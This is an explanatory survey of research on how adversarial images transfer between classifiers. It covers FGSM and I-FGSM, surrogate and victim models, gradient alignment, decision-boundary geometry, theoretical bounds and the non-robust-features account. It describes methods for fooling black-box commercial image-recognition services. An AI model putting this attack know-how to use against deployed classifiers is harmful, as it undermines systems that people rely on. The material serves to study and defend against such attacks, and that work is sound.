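# Transferability of adversarial examples across models, and whether attacks that map an image directly to its adversarial version transfer better

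## Adversarial examples and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the subject concerns photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, a photograph of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a person. The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the original "panda" but labels the copy "gibbon" with high confidence.

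The same altered image often also fools models that the attacker didn't use to make it, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is common between some pairs of models and rare between others. Researchers have worked extensively since 2013 to explain this difference and to make adversarial examples that transfer more reliably.

### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image classifier $f$ takes such a list $x$, outputs a probability for every label in a fixed set, and predicts the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 labels. Each image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions with different labels.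 The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes, and an adversarial example is an image that has been moved a short distance across it.

The two families of classifier relevant here are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels and its later layers to larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from any two patches, however far apart.

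Both kinds learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $y$:

$$L(f(x), y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A model's loss on an image is about 0.1 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. In some formulas $f$ stands for the predicted label, and in others for the full set of probabilities.

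The change to the image is called the perturbation, $\delta = x^{adv} - x$, and the largest size allowed is the budget, $\epsilon$. Most of the literature measures size by the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single colour value. The usual budget, 16/255, means that no red, green or blue value may change by more than 16 of its 255 steps, though all 150,528 values may change that much at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept their main experiments to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The norm is a crude measure of how visible a change is to people, but it is easy to compute and enforce.

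With these pieces an attack becomes an optimisation problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark and review of more than a hundred attacks, write it as

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

An untargeted attack searches all images within the budget for the one on which the model does worst, and it succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label $y^t$ and minimises $L(f(x'), y^t)$ instead, which pushes the model towards that label. An untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed with any of 999 labels, compared with one for a targeted attack.

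### FGSM and I-FGSM

Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. The simplest approximation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists, for each colour value in the image, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear:

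$$L(f(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$$

Under the maximum norm every colour value has its own allowance, and using it up takes nothing from the others. The best move, if the linear approximation holds, is therefore to shift every value by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

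The formula also shows why such small changes can have a large effect. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and that sum has 150,528 terms, one for each colour value. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a single linear unit. If the unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays the same. If each colour value shifts the output by one ten-thousandth, the total shift is about 15.

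But the approximation is only good near $x$, and a full step of 16/255 may land somewhere the gradient no longer describes. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step with several small ones. They called the result the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. It runs as follows:

1. Set $x_0^{adv} = x$, the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_t^{adv}$.
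3. Shift every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result, so that no value lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $T$ steps are complete.

As one formula,

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t^{adv}), y)\big)\Big\}$$

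The targeted version replaces $y$ with $y^t$ and puts a minus sign in front of $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, so a colour value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten. The extra steps make the attack more effective against the model that supplies the gradients. In their benchmark, FGSM fools the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and I-FGSM on 99.6%.

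### Surrogate, victim and success rate

Both methods use the gradient, which can be computed only with the model's parameters. An attacker who has these is in the white-box setting. Otherwise, the attacker can run the attack on another model and hope that the result also fools the intended target. The model that the attacker has in full is the surrogate, $f_s$, and the model under test, which is not used to make the adversarial example, is the victim, $f_v$. An adversarial example transfers if it fools a victim, while fooling the surrogate counts only as white-box success.

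Wang and colleagues used I-FGSM to make adversarial examples on ResNet-50, then tested the same images on other models. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, the white-box setting, but on only 36.5% against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% against a vision transformer.

These percentages are attack success rates. For $N$ adversarial examples, the untargeted and targeted versions are

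$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f_v(x_i^{adv}) = y_i^t\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here $N$ counts everything the attack produced, including images that fooled nothing; researchers commonly go on calling those adversarial examples too.

Papers count successful transfers differently, which can affect the reported rate. The untargeted formula above, which the 2026 benchmark uses, includes images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, so part of that 7.5% may not be due to the attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as the share of adversarial examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. Counting only those examples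 makes little difference for I-FGSM on ResNet-50, where nearly all of them fool the surrogate, but for FGSM it removes about half the images from the denominator.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided the first problem by using 100 images that all their models classified correctly when clean. Their results are also the clearest early evidence that targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. When they optimised each image against one surrogate, the untargeted examples fooled each of the other four convolutional networks between 61% and 95% of the time. The surrogate gave the targeted examples the chosen label every time, but the other networks did so at most 4% of the time.

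Those untargeted figures are not directly comparable with the benchmark's, because the perturbations were larger. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Liu and colleagues report the equivalent of 79% success, whereas the benchmark reported 36.5% for I-FGSM in 2026. Liu and colleagues' perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 255-step scale, so some colour values must have moved by at least that much, well over the benchmark's budget of 16. The larger perturbations probably explain much of the difference in success, though the optimisers and images also differed.

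### How researchers discovered transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported both adversarial examples for deep networks and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's prediction, then found that some of the perturbed images also fooled other networks. This may seem surprising, since the exact form of a minimal perturbation looks like an accident of one training run.

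Their most telling test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused the second to err 5.9% of the time, a small increase over the 2.4% caused by random noise of about the same size. When the researchers scaled up the perturbations, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of matching strength. So the perturbations pointed in directions that harmed both networks, even when the original perturbations were too small to make the second network misclassify an image.

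Goodfellow and colleagues found the next year that when two models both misclassify an adversarial example, they often give it the same wrong label. If adversarial examples came from each model's own overfitting, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to match.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) showed in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that transfer, until then a curiosity, was a security problem. Working on MNIST, they found that adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of model. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples they had made on a logistic regression. Deep networks were harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples made on any other kind of model. They then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without access to the internals. They sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression on the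 labels it returned, and made adversarial examples on this surrogate. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

Liu and colleagues qualified those numbers by pointing out that the attackers in such experiments controlled the hosted model's training data, and that the datasets were small. In their own, harder test, they submitted ImageNet photographs to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data, model type and label set they did not know, and they used no queries to build a surrogate. Most of their untargeted examples worked. Of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 2% received labels close to the intended target. The researchers judged which labels were close or unrelated themselves, because Clarifai's vocabulary does not match ImageNet's.

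Many companies offer image recognition as an online service without releasing the model. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) lists Google, Microsoft, Clarifai and Face++ among the providers open to this kind of attack. Keeping the parameters secret blocks white-box attacks, and limiting queries hampers attacks that probe the service and adjust, but neither stops an attacker who prepares the image on a surrogate and submits it once. The severity of the threat depends on how well the image transfers, and the 7.5% figure shows that a basic attack on the wrong surrogate can be close to harmless.

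### Two ways to make an adversarial example

I-FGSM starts afresh with every image. It follows the surrogate's gradient from that image's own starting point, and nothing it computes is of use for the next one. It is a per-image attack:

$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_s(x+\delta), y), \quad \text{solved again for each } x$$

A direct-mapping attack puts the work earlier. The attacker trains a network, the generator $G$, on a large set of images, adjusting its parameters $\theta$ until its outputs fool the surrogate. In the simplest form,

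$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_s(G_\theta(x)), y)\big], \quad \text{solved once}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images and the generator's outputs must stay within the same budget. From then on, $G$ turns any new image into its adversarial version in a single pass. Gu and colleagues divide the whole literature along this line, into optimisation-based and generation-based methods.

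A generator that maps an image directly to its adversarial version is faster than ten-step I-FGSM, which needs ten gradient computations for each image. Its adversarial examples are also claimed to transfer better. This is somewhat plausible, because the generator doesn't use the surrogate's gradient at a new image, so it has less opportunity to exploit the surrogate's peculiarities around that point. But the generator learned to fool classifiers entirely from that surrogate, so it may have learned its peculiarities too.

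The question is whether attacks that map an image directly to its adversarial version transfer better than attacks that optimise each image separately, when both have the same surrogate and the same budget. If they do, the gain could come from the mapping itself or from something that usually accompanies it, such as the large set of training images or a different loss.

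## Aligned gradients and similar decision boundaries

An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient learns nothing about the victim, so the perturbation can work on the victim only if the two models respond to it similarly. Researchers have measured this similarity by comparing the models' gradients at the same image and by comparing where their decision boundaries lie. The two measurements largely agree on small models, but on ImageNet networks the boundaries look far more alike than the gradients do.

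### What a transferred step does to the victim's loss

Write $g_s$ and $g_v$ for the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the victim's loss at the clean image. The linear approximation behind FGSM holds for the victim too, wherever the perturbation came from:

$$\Delta L_v = L(f_v(x+\delta), y) - L(f_v(x), y) \approx \delta \cdot g_v$$

FGSM on the surrogate sets $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. Substituting this gives

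$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{v,i} \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |g_{v,i}|$$

The right-hand side is the increase in the victim's loss from a white-box attack. The step at each colour value contributes its full share of that increase if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers the loss by the same amount if the signs differ.

Take an image with only three colour values and a budget of 0.1:

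| Colour value | Surrogate's gradient | Step taken | Victim's gradient | Change in victim's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.01 |

The victim's loss rises by 0.03. A white-box attack would have raised it by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.09, so the transferred step achieves a third of the possible increase. The same step raises the surrogate's loss by the full 0.09, so the attacker can't tell from the surrogate that the step worked less well on the victim. If every entry of the victim's gradient were twice as large, its loss would rise by 0.06 out of a possible 0.18, which is still a third. Gradient alignment determines the fraction of the possible increase that transfers, and the size of the victim's gradient determines how large that possible increase is.

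The fraction depends on how the budget measures size. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the best step on the surrogate is $\epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$, and

$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon \, \|g_v\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example it is 0.66, so the transferred step would achieve two thirds of the possible gain. FGSM does worse because it ignores the sizes of the surrogate's gradient entries. It takes a full step on the second colour value, where the surrogate's gradient is small and has the wrong sign for the victim.

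A rise in the loss doesn't guarantee a misclassification, of course. That also depends on how confident the victim was to begin with.

### Testing the first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the Euclidean version of this result and tested it. Besides the size of the victim's gradient and the cosine, they measured the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of the same kind of data. If this variance is high, the peak an attack finds in the surrogate's loss may be an accident of its training data and may not exist in the victim's loss.

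Their main experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the victims on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models included logistic regression, support vector machines and a neural network with two small hidden layers, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complexity during training and tends to produce a smoother function.

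For every type of model that could be attacked using gradients, the strongly regularised victim had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than the weakly regularised one. This comparison only works within one type, because the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but wasn't the most vulnerable model. Gradient alignment can be compared across types, and it correlated with the ratio of the victim's error under a transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack.

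Strongly regularised surrogates were also less variable, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Strong regularisation therefore makes a model both harder to fool and a better surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found similar results for a detector of Android malware, where the attacker adds features to a malicious app until the detector accepts it.

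This evidence supports the first-order account well, but it comes from models on which that account is likely to hold. Several are linear or nearly so, and each had only two classes to separate. A deep network with 1,000 labels is much less linear between the clean image and the limit of the perturbation budget.

### How much adversarial space two models share

The loss rises fastest along the gradient, but other directions also raise it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of an image could fool one model, and how many of those also fooled a second. The more such directions each model has, the more likely the two models are to share some.

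Their method follows from a short piece of geometry. Suppose the loss must rise by $\gamma$ for the model to make a mistake, and the budget allows a Euclidean length of $\epsilon$. A perturbation then works, to first order, if its component along the gradient is large enough. Perpendicular perturbations have to divide the gradient's squared length among themselves, so the largest number that can all work is

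$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2 \|g\|_2^2}{\gamma^2} \right\rfloor$$

up to the number of pixels. If a full step along the gradient raises the loss by five times what is needed, there is room for 25 perpendicular directions.

On two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the researchers found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the victim. When they added random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions, the surrogate misclassified 99% of the resulting images and the victim 89%, so the directions border a continuous region of errors rather than isolated ones.

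The figures were much lower for convolutional networks, which are closer to the models most transfer attacks target. There were 15.18 directions on the surrogate, and only 2.24 transferred. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the victim 63% of the time. The budget was also large, since a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 5 over 784 pixels typically changes each pixel by 18% of the brightness range.

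Tramèr and colleagues next measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie. From each test image, they moved in a straight line until the first model changed its prediction, then recorded how much sooner or later a second model did so. They moved in the adversarial direction, toward the nearest image from another class, and in random directions. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image in all three types of direction. The main exception was the support vector machine as surrogate, for which the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger.

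These distances explain why larger perturbations transfer better. With two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. A perturbation that barely crosses the first boundary often stops short of the second, but one of length 5 goes well past both. When the victim had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, which is still small compared with a perturbation of length 5. This probably also explains why Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations transferred better once scaled up.

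Decision boundaries may lie close together simply because the models learned from similar data. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, a perturbation that needs no surrogate model. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%.

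The researchers also built a case in which transfer fails. They set two pixels at the centre of each digit to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. No weighted sum of the two pixels separates the classes, so a linear model can't use them to tell 3s from 7s. A quadratic model can, because it can multiply the pixels together, and the sign of the product gives the class.

Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but ordinary gradient steps fooled only the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Adversarial examples therefore transfer only if the models rely on some of the same features of the data, even when both models are accurate and easy to fool.

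### Gradients and boundaries on ImageNet

The first-order account looks much weaker on large networks. Liu and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradients of each pair of their five ImageNet networks. Averaged over 100 images, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Yet a single step along VGG-16's gradient fooled each of the other four networks on 80% to 93% of images. Random noise of about the same size fooled the five networks on 14% to 33% of images.

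A cosine of 0.02 may still be useful to an attacker. The step along VGG-16's gradient had a root-mean-square size of about 24 on the 255-step scale, so its component along a victim's own gradient was about 0.5. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) attacked AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a label. These perturbations averaged about 0.16 on the same scale. Random noise of the same size as the VGG-16 step would have a component of only about 0.06, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.003, and half of the time that component would point the wrong way. This is a rough comparison across different networks, but it suggests that slight alignment could be enough when the attack can make a large perturbation.

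The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the victim's gradient stays the same along the whole step. In one example, Liu and colleagues moved an image along VGG-16's gradient, and ResNet-152's prediction alternated between right and wrong, with four separate stretches in which the image was adversarial. When they moved an image the opposite way, which should make the correct label more likely, it reached the boundary much sooner than it did in a random direction. At such distances, the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the victim's predictions.

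The networks' decision boundaries were more alike than their gradients. For a photograph of an anemone fish, the researchers plotted each network's predictions on a plane through the image, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The region that each network labeled correctly had nearly the same outline in all five. VGG-16's region also contained a small hole where only VGG-16 was wrong, and an adversarial example that lands in such a hole will fool only that network. This might explain why very small perturbations transfer so poorly. At a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6, the white-box attacks fooled the surrogate every time but the other networks at most 16% of the time.

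The same plane helps explain why targeted attacks transfer less often. An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the correct label, which has much the same outline in all the networks, whereas a targeted attack has to enter the region of one chosen label, and the locations of those regions vary much more between networks. Close to the image, the first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Further out, the labels differed even among the ResNets. When two networks both misclassified an adversarial example made on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time. That is far above chance, given 999 possible wrong labels, but too low for an attacker who needs a particular one.

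No network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the plane, so for at least 979 labels it contains no targeted adversarial example. A single gradient step explores only one line in such a plane, and Liu and colleagues' single-step targeted attacks produced the chosen label only 1% of the time even on the surrogate. Optimising over many steps solves this problem on the surrogate but not on the victim. When the researchers optimised a perturbation against four networks together, the fifth had a much smaller region for the target label in roughly the same place. The plots cover one photograph and two planes, so they illustrate the difficulty of targeted transfer but don't measure how general it is.

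### Bounds on transfer

Two models can easily have similar boundaries and nearly perpendicular gradients if the boundaries are jagged, as Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS*, a study of how to build groups of models that resist transfer. Two jagged lines can run close together over their whole length but face in different directions at almost every point. Because the lines are close, an adversarial example that crosses one will usually cross the other. For smooth boundaries, perpendicular gradients are much stronger evidence that the models really differ.

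They made this precise by defining smoothness. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of the loss by at most $\beta r$. A linear function has $\beta = 0$. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$, the first-order estimate of the loss is off by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. This bound grows with $\epsilon^2$, while the first-order term grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

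Yang and colleagues count an example as transferred if both models classify the clean image correctly and both make the intended mistake on the altered one. Their upper bound on the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_v}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

- $\xi_s$ and $\xi_v$ are the two models' average losses on clean data.
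- $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's target label on a clean image. For untargeted attacks, it is the smallest loss for any wrong label.
- $B$ is a limit on the size of both models' gradients.
- $\overline{S}$ is the largest cosine between the two gradients at any image and label.

The bound holds only while the denominator is positive, so it applies only to small perturbation budgets. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two models' gradients, because the best perturbation for attacking both models points halfway between those gradients.

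The bound can give a weaker guarantee for rough models with perpendicular gradients than for smooth models with aligned ones. As a made-up example, suppose $\xi_s + \xi_v = 0.2$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\epsilon B = 1$. For smooth models with $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, the bound is 8% if the gradients can align perfectly and 7.2% if they are always perpendicular. For rougher models with $\beta\epsilon^2 = 2.5$, it is 40% and 25%.

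There is also a lower bound. For a targeted attack that fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\rho) - (\eta_s + \eta_v) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\rho) + c_s(1-\rho)}{c_v + \epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\rho)}{c_v+\epsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

Here $\eta_s$ and $\eta_v$ are the models' error rates on clean images, and $\underline{S}$ is the smallest cosine between their gradients. The constants $c_s$ and $c_v$ come from the distance that a perturbation must travel along each model's gradient before the target label wins, including an allowance for curvature:

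$$c_s = \max_x \frac{\min_y \ell_s(x^{adv}, y) - \ell_s(x, y^t) + \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_s(x, y^t)\|_2}, \qquad c_v = \min_x \frac{\min_y \ell_v(x^{adv}, y) - \ell_v(x, y^t) - \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x \ell_v(x, y^t)\|_2}$$

where $\ell_s(x,y)$ is short for $L(f_s(x), y)$, and likewise for the victim. Both constants are normally negative, and a more negative value means a longer distance. The untargeted bound has a similar form.

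Yang and colleagues treat everything except the cosine as roughly constant and write the lower bound as $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, with $C$ and $k$ positive. In this form, better alignment guarantees more transfer, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the guarantee. But the bound can exceed zero only if $c_v > c_s$, which means the hardest image on the victim must require a shorter distance than the easiest image on the surrogate. The bound also guarantees nothing once the smallest cosine falls to 0.5, and the average cosines on ImageNet were 0.04 or less. The bound therefore shows which quantities matter but can't predict success rates for networks like those.

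The accompanying experiments give more direct support for the role of smoothness. The researchers trained groups of models on MNIST and attacked each group as a whole with a 50-step gradient attack and a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A group trained only to make its models' gradients closer to perpendicular classified none of the attacked images correctly, while a group also penalised for large gradients throughout the neighbourhood of each image classified 93% correctly. Smaller gradients also make each model harder to fool by itself, so reduced transfer can explain only part of this gain. A separate test of transfer between the models in a group gives clearer evidence. The combined method made transfer rare, but an older training method that penalised similar gradients and not roughness did not.

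### Curved directions

Smoothness in this sense limits how fast the loss can bend anywhere. It can differ greatly from the curvature of the decision boundary, which describes the boundary's own shape and depends on direction, much as a cylinder is flat along its length and curved around it. Tramèr and colleagues tried an attack that accounted for the curvature of the loss on a small MNIST network. Its best perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient, and the best one perpendicular to the gradient caused no misclassifications.

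Jetley and colleagues studied how decision boundaries curve in convolutional networks. For each class, they moved images from other classes to that class's boundary and computed the matrix of second derivatives of the difference between the two class scores. They averaged this matrix over many images, then found its principal directions and how strongly the boundary curves in each.

Earlier work had found that a network's decision boundary is almost flat in most directions, that networks hardly react to changes in those directions, and that different images share the few strongly curved ones. Jetley and colleagues found that networks also use the curved directions to classify. When they kept only the components of each image along a relatively small number of the most curved directions, the networks often retained much of their accuracy. Accuracy was much lower with the same number of flat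 directions. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks, including FGSM, were also concentrated in the curved directions.

The network's response along such a direction was surprisingly crude. Adding a faint diamond-striped pattern to a picture of a deer made one network label it "frog", and the pattern had a similar effect on most other images. This is why universal perturbations, fixed changes that each fool a model on most images, can exist. Defenders can't simply remove the vulnerable directions, because doing so also reduces accuracy.

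Directions shared across images would help an attacker who wants one trained network to handle every image, though they may not be shared across models. The claim that a direct mapping depends less on the boundary around any single image draws on a similar intuition. But the averaging step favours directions that images have in common, because curvature that differs from image to image tends to cancel out. The method is therefore better at finding shared structure than at measuring how much of the boundary is specific to each image.

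Jetley and colleagues report one experiment that resembles transfer. They computed DeepFool perturbations on AlexNet, then tested them on the same network with an added step that shrank each image from 227 to 200 pixels on a side and enlarged it again. The share of images whose label changed fell from 100% to 32.75%. Doubling the perturbations raised it to 77.25%, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 97.65%, with the perturbations still only about 2% of the size of the images. This fits the distances between boundaries on MNIST, where a perturbation that just crosses one boundary may not reach the next, while a larger one crosses both. However, the result is only weak evidence about separately trained networks, because both tests used the same network.

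## Features that different models learn from the same data

The only obvious reason for two networks with different random starting parameters to end up with similar decision boundaries is that they learn from the same kind of data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Classifiers learn these patterns because they are useful, and an attack that reverses one on the surrogate will often fool a victim that learned it too.

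The feature account explains why two models are alike, which the geometric account doesn't, and so it makes additional predictions. It predicts that a perturbation contains information about the wrong class that an untrained network can learn from. It also predicts that transfer depends on the images and the task that the models learned from, and that transfer persists when the labels change if the same patterns are useful for both sets of labels.

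### Robust and non-robust features

A feature here is any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, written as $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] = \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change that the budget allows to every image:

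$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The feature is non-robust if this worst-case value is negative, which means the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

For a linear feature $\phi(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and a maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$, an attack can lower the feature's correlation with the label from $\rho$ to $\rho - \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.2$, the correlation is still 0.3 after the attack, so the feature is robust. If $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.8$, the correlation falls to −0.3 and the feature is non-robust. A feature that measures a faint pattern needs large weights to reach a variance of 1, so such features tend to be non-robust.

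Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because it only lowers the loss on unaltered images, where both are useful. Non-robust features usually look like noise to people, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### Learning from wrong labels

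Ilyas and colleagues tested their account with a training set designed so that only non-robust features would predict the right class. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
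3. Run a targeted attack on the ResNet-50 to push the image towards its new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. Test that network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 2.3 of the 255 steps for a typical colour value. Nearly the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

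| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels moved by one place | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. Moving the labels by one place makes the visible content misleading, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call every clean dog a frog. But the new network gave clean CIFAR-10 images their true label 43.7% of the time and the moved label only 16.2% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations.

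The result for random labels is weaker evidence. An attack that pushes an image towards "frog" may also add a faint trace of a robust frog feature, and when labels are random, the image's visible content doesn't counteract that trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on robust features alone. The classifier reached 23.5% on clean images after training on the randomly labelled set, but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the set with moved labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

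Another objection was that the new network might just be copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that it couldn't be copying parameters, because the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture. They argued that copying the old network's features would support their account, because copied features could only help on clean images if they were useful there.

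They also trained five architectures on the moved-label set, then measured how often adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbed images, and the same held for targeted attacks. This correlation is suggestive at most, because there were only five architectures and some may just be better at learning anything.

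### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, provided a stronger test by building adversarial examples that don't transfer. The attack uses ten helper networks $f_i$, which have the same design and training data as the surrogate but different random starting points. It minimises

$$L(f_s(x'), y^t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

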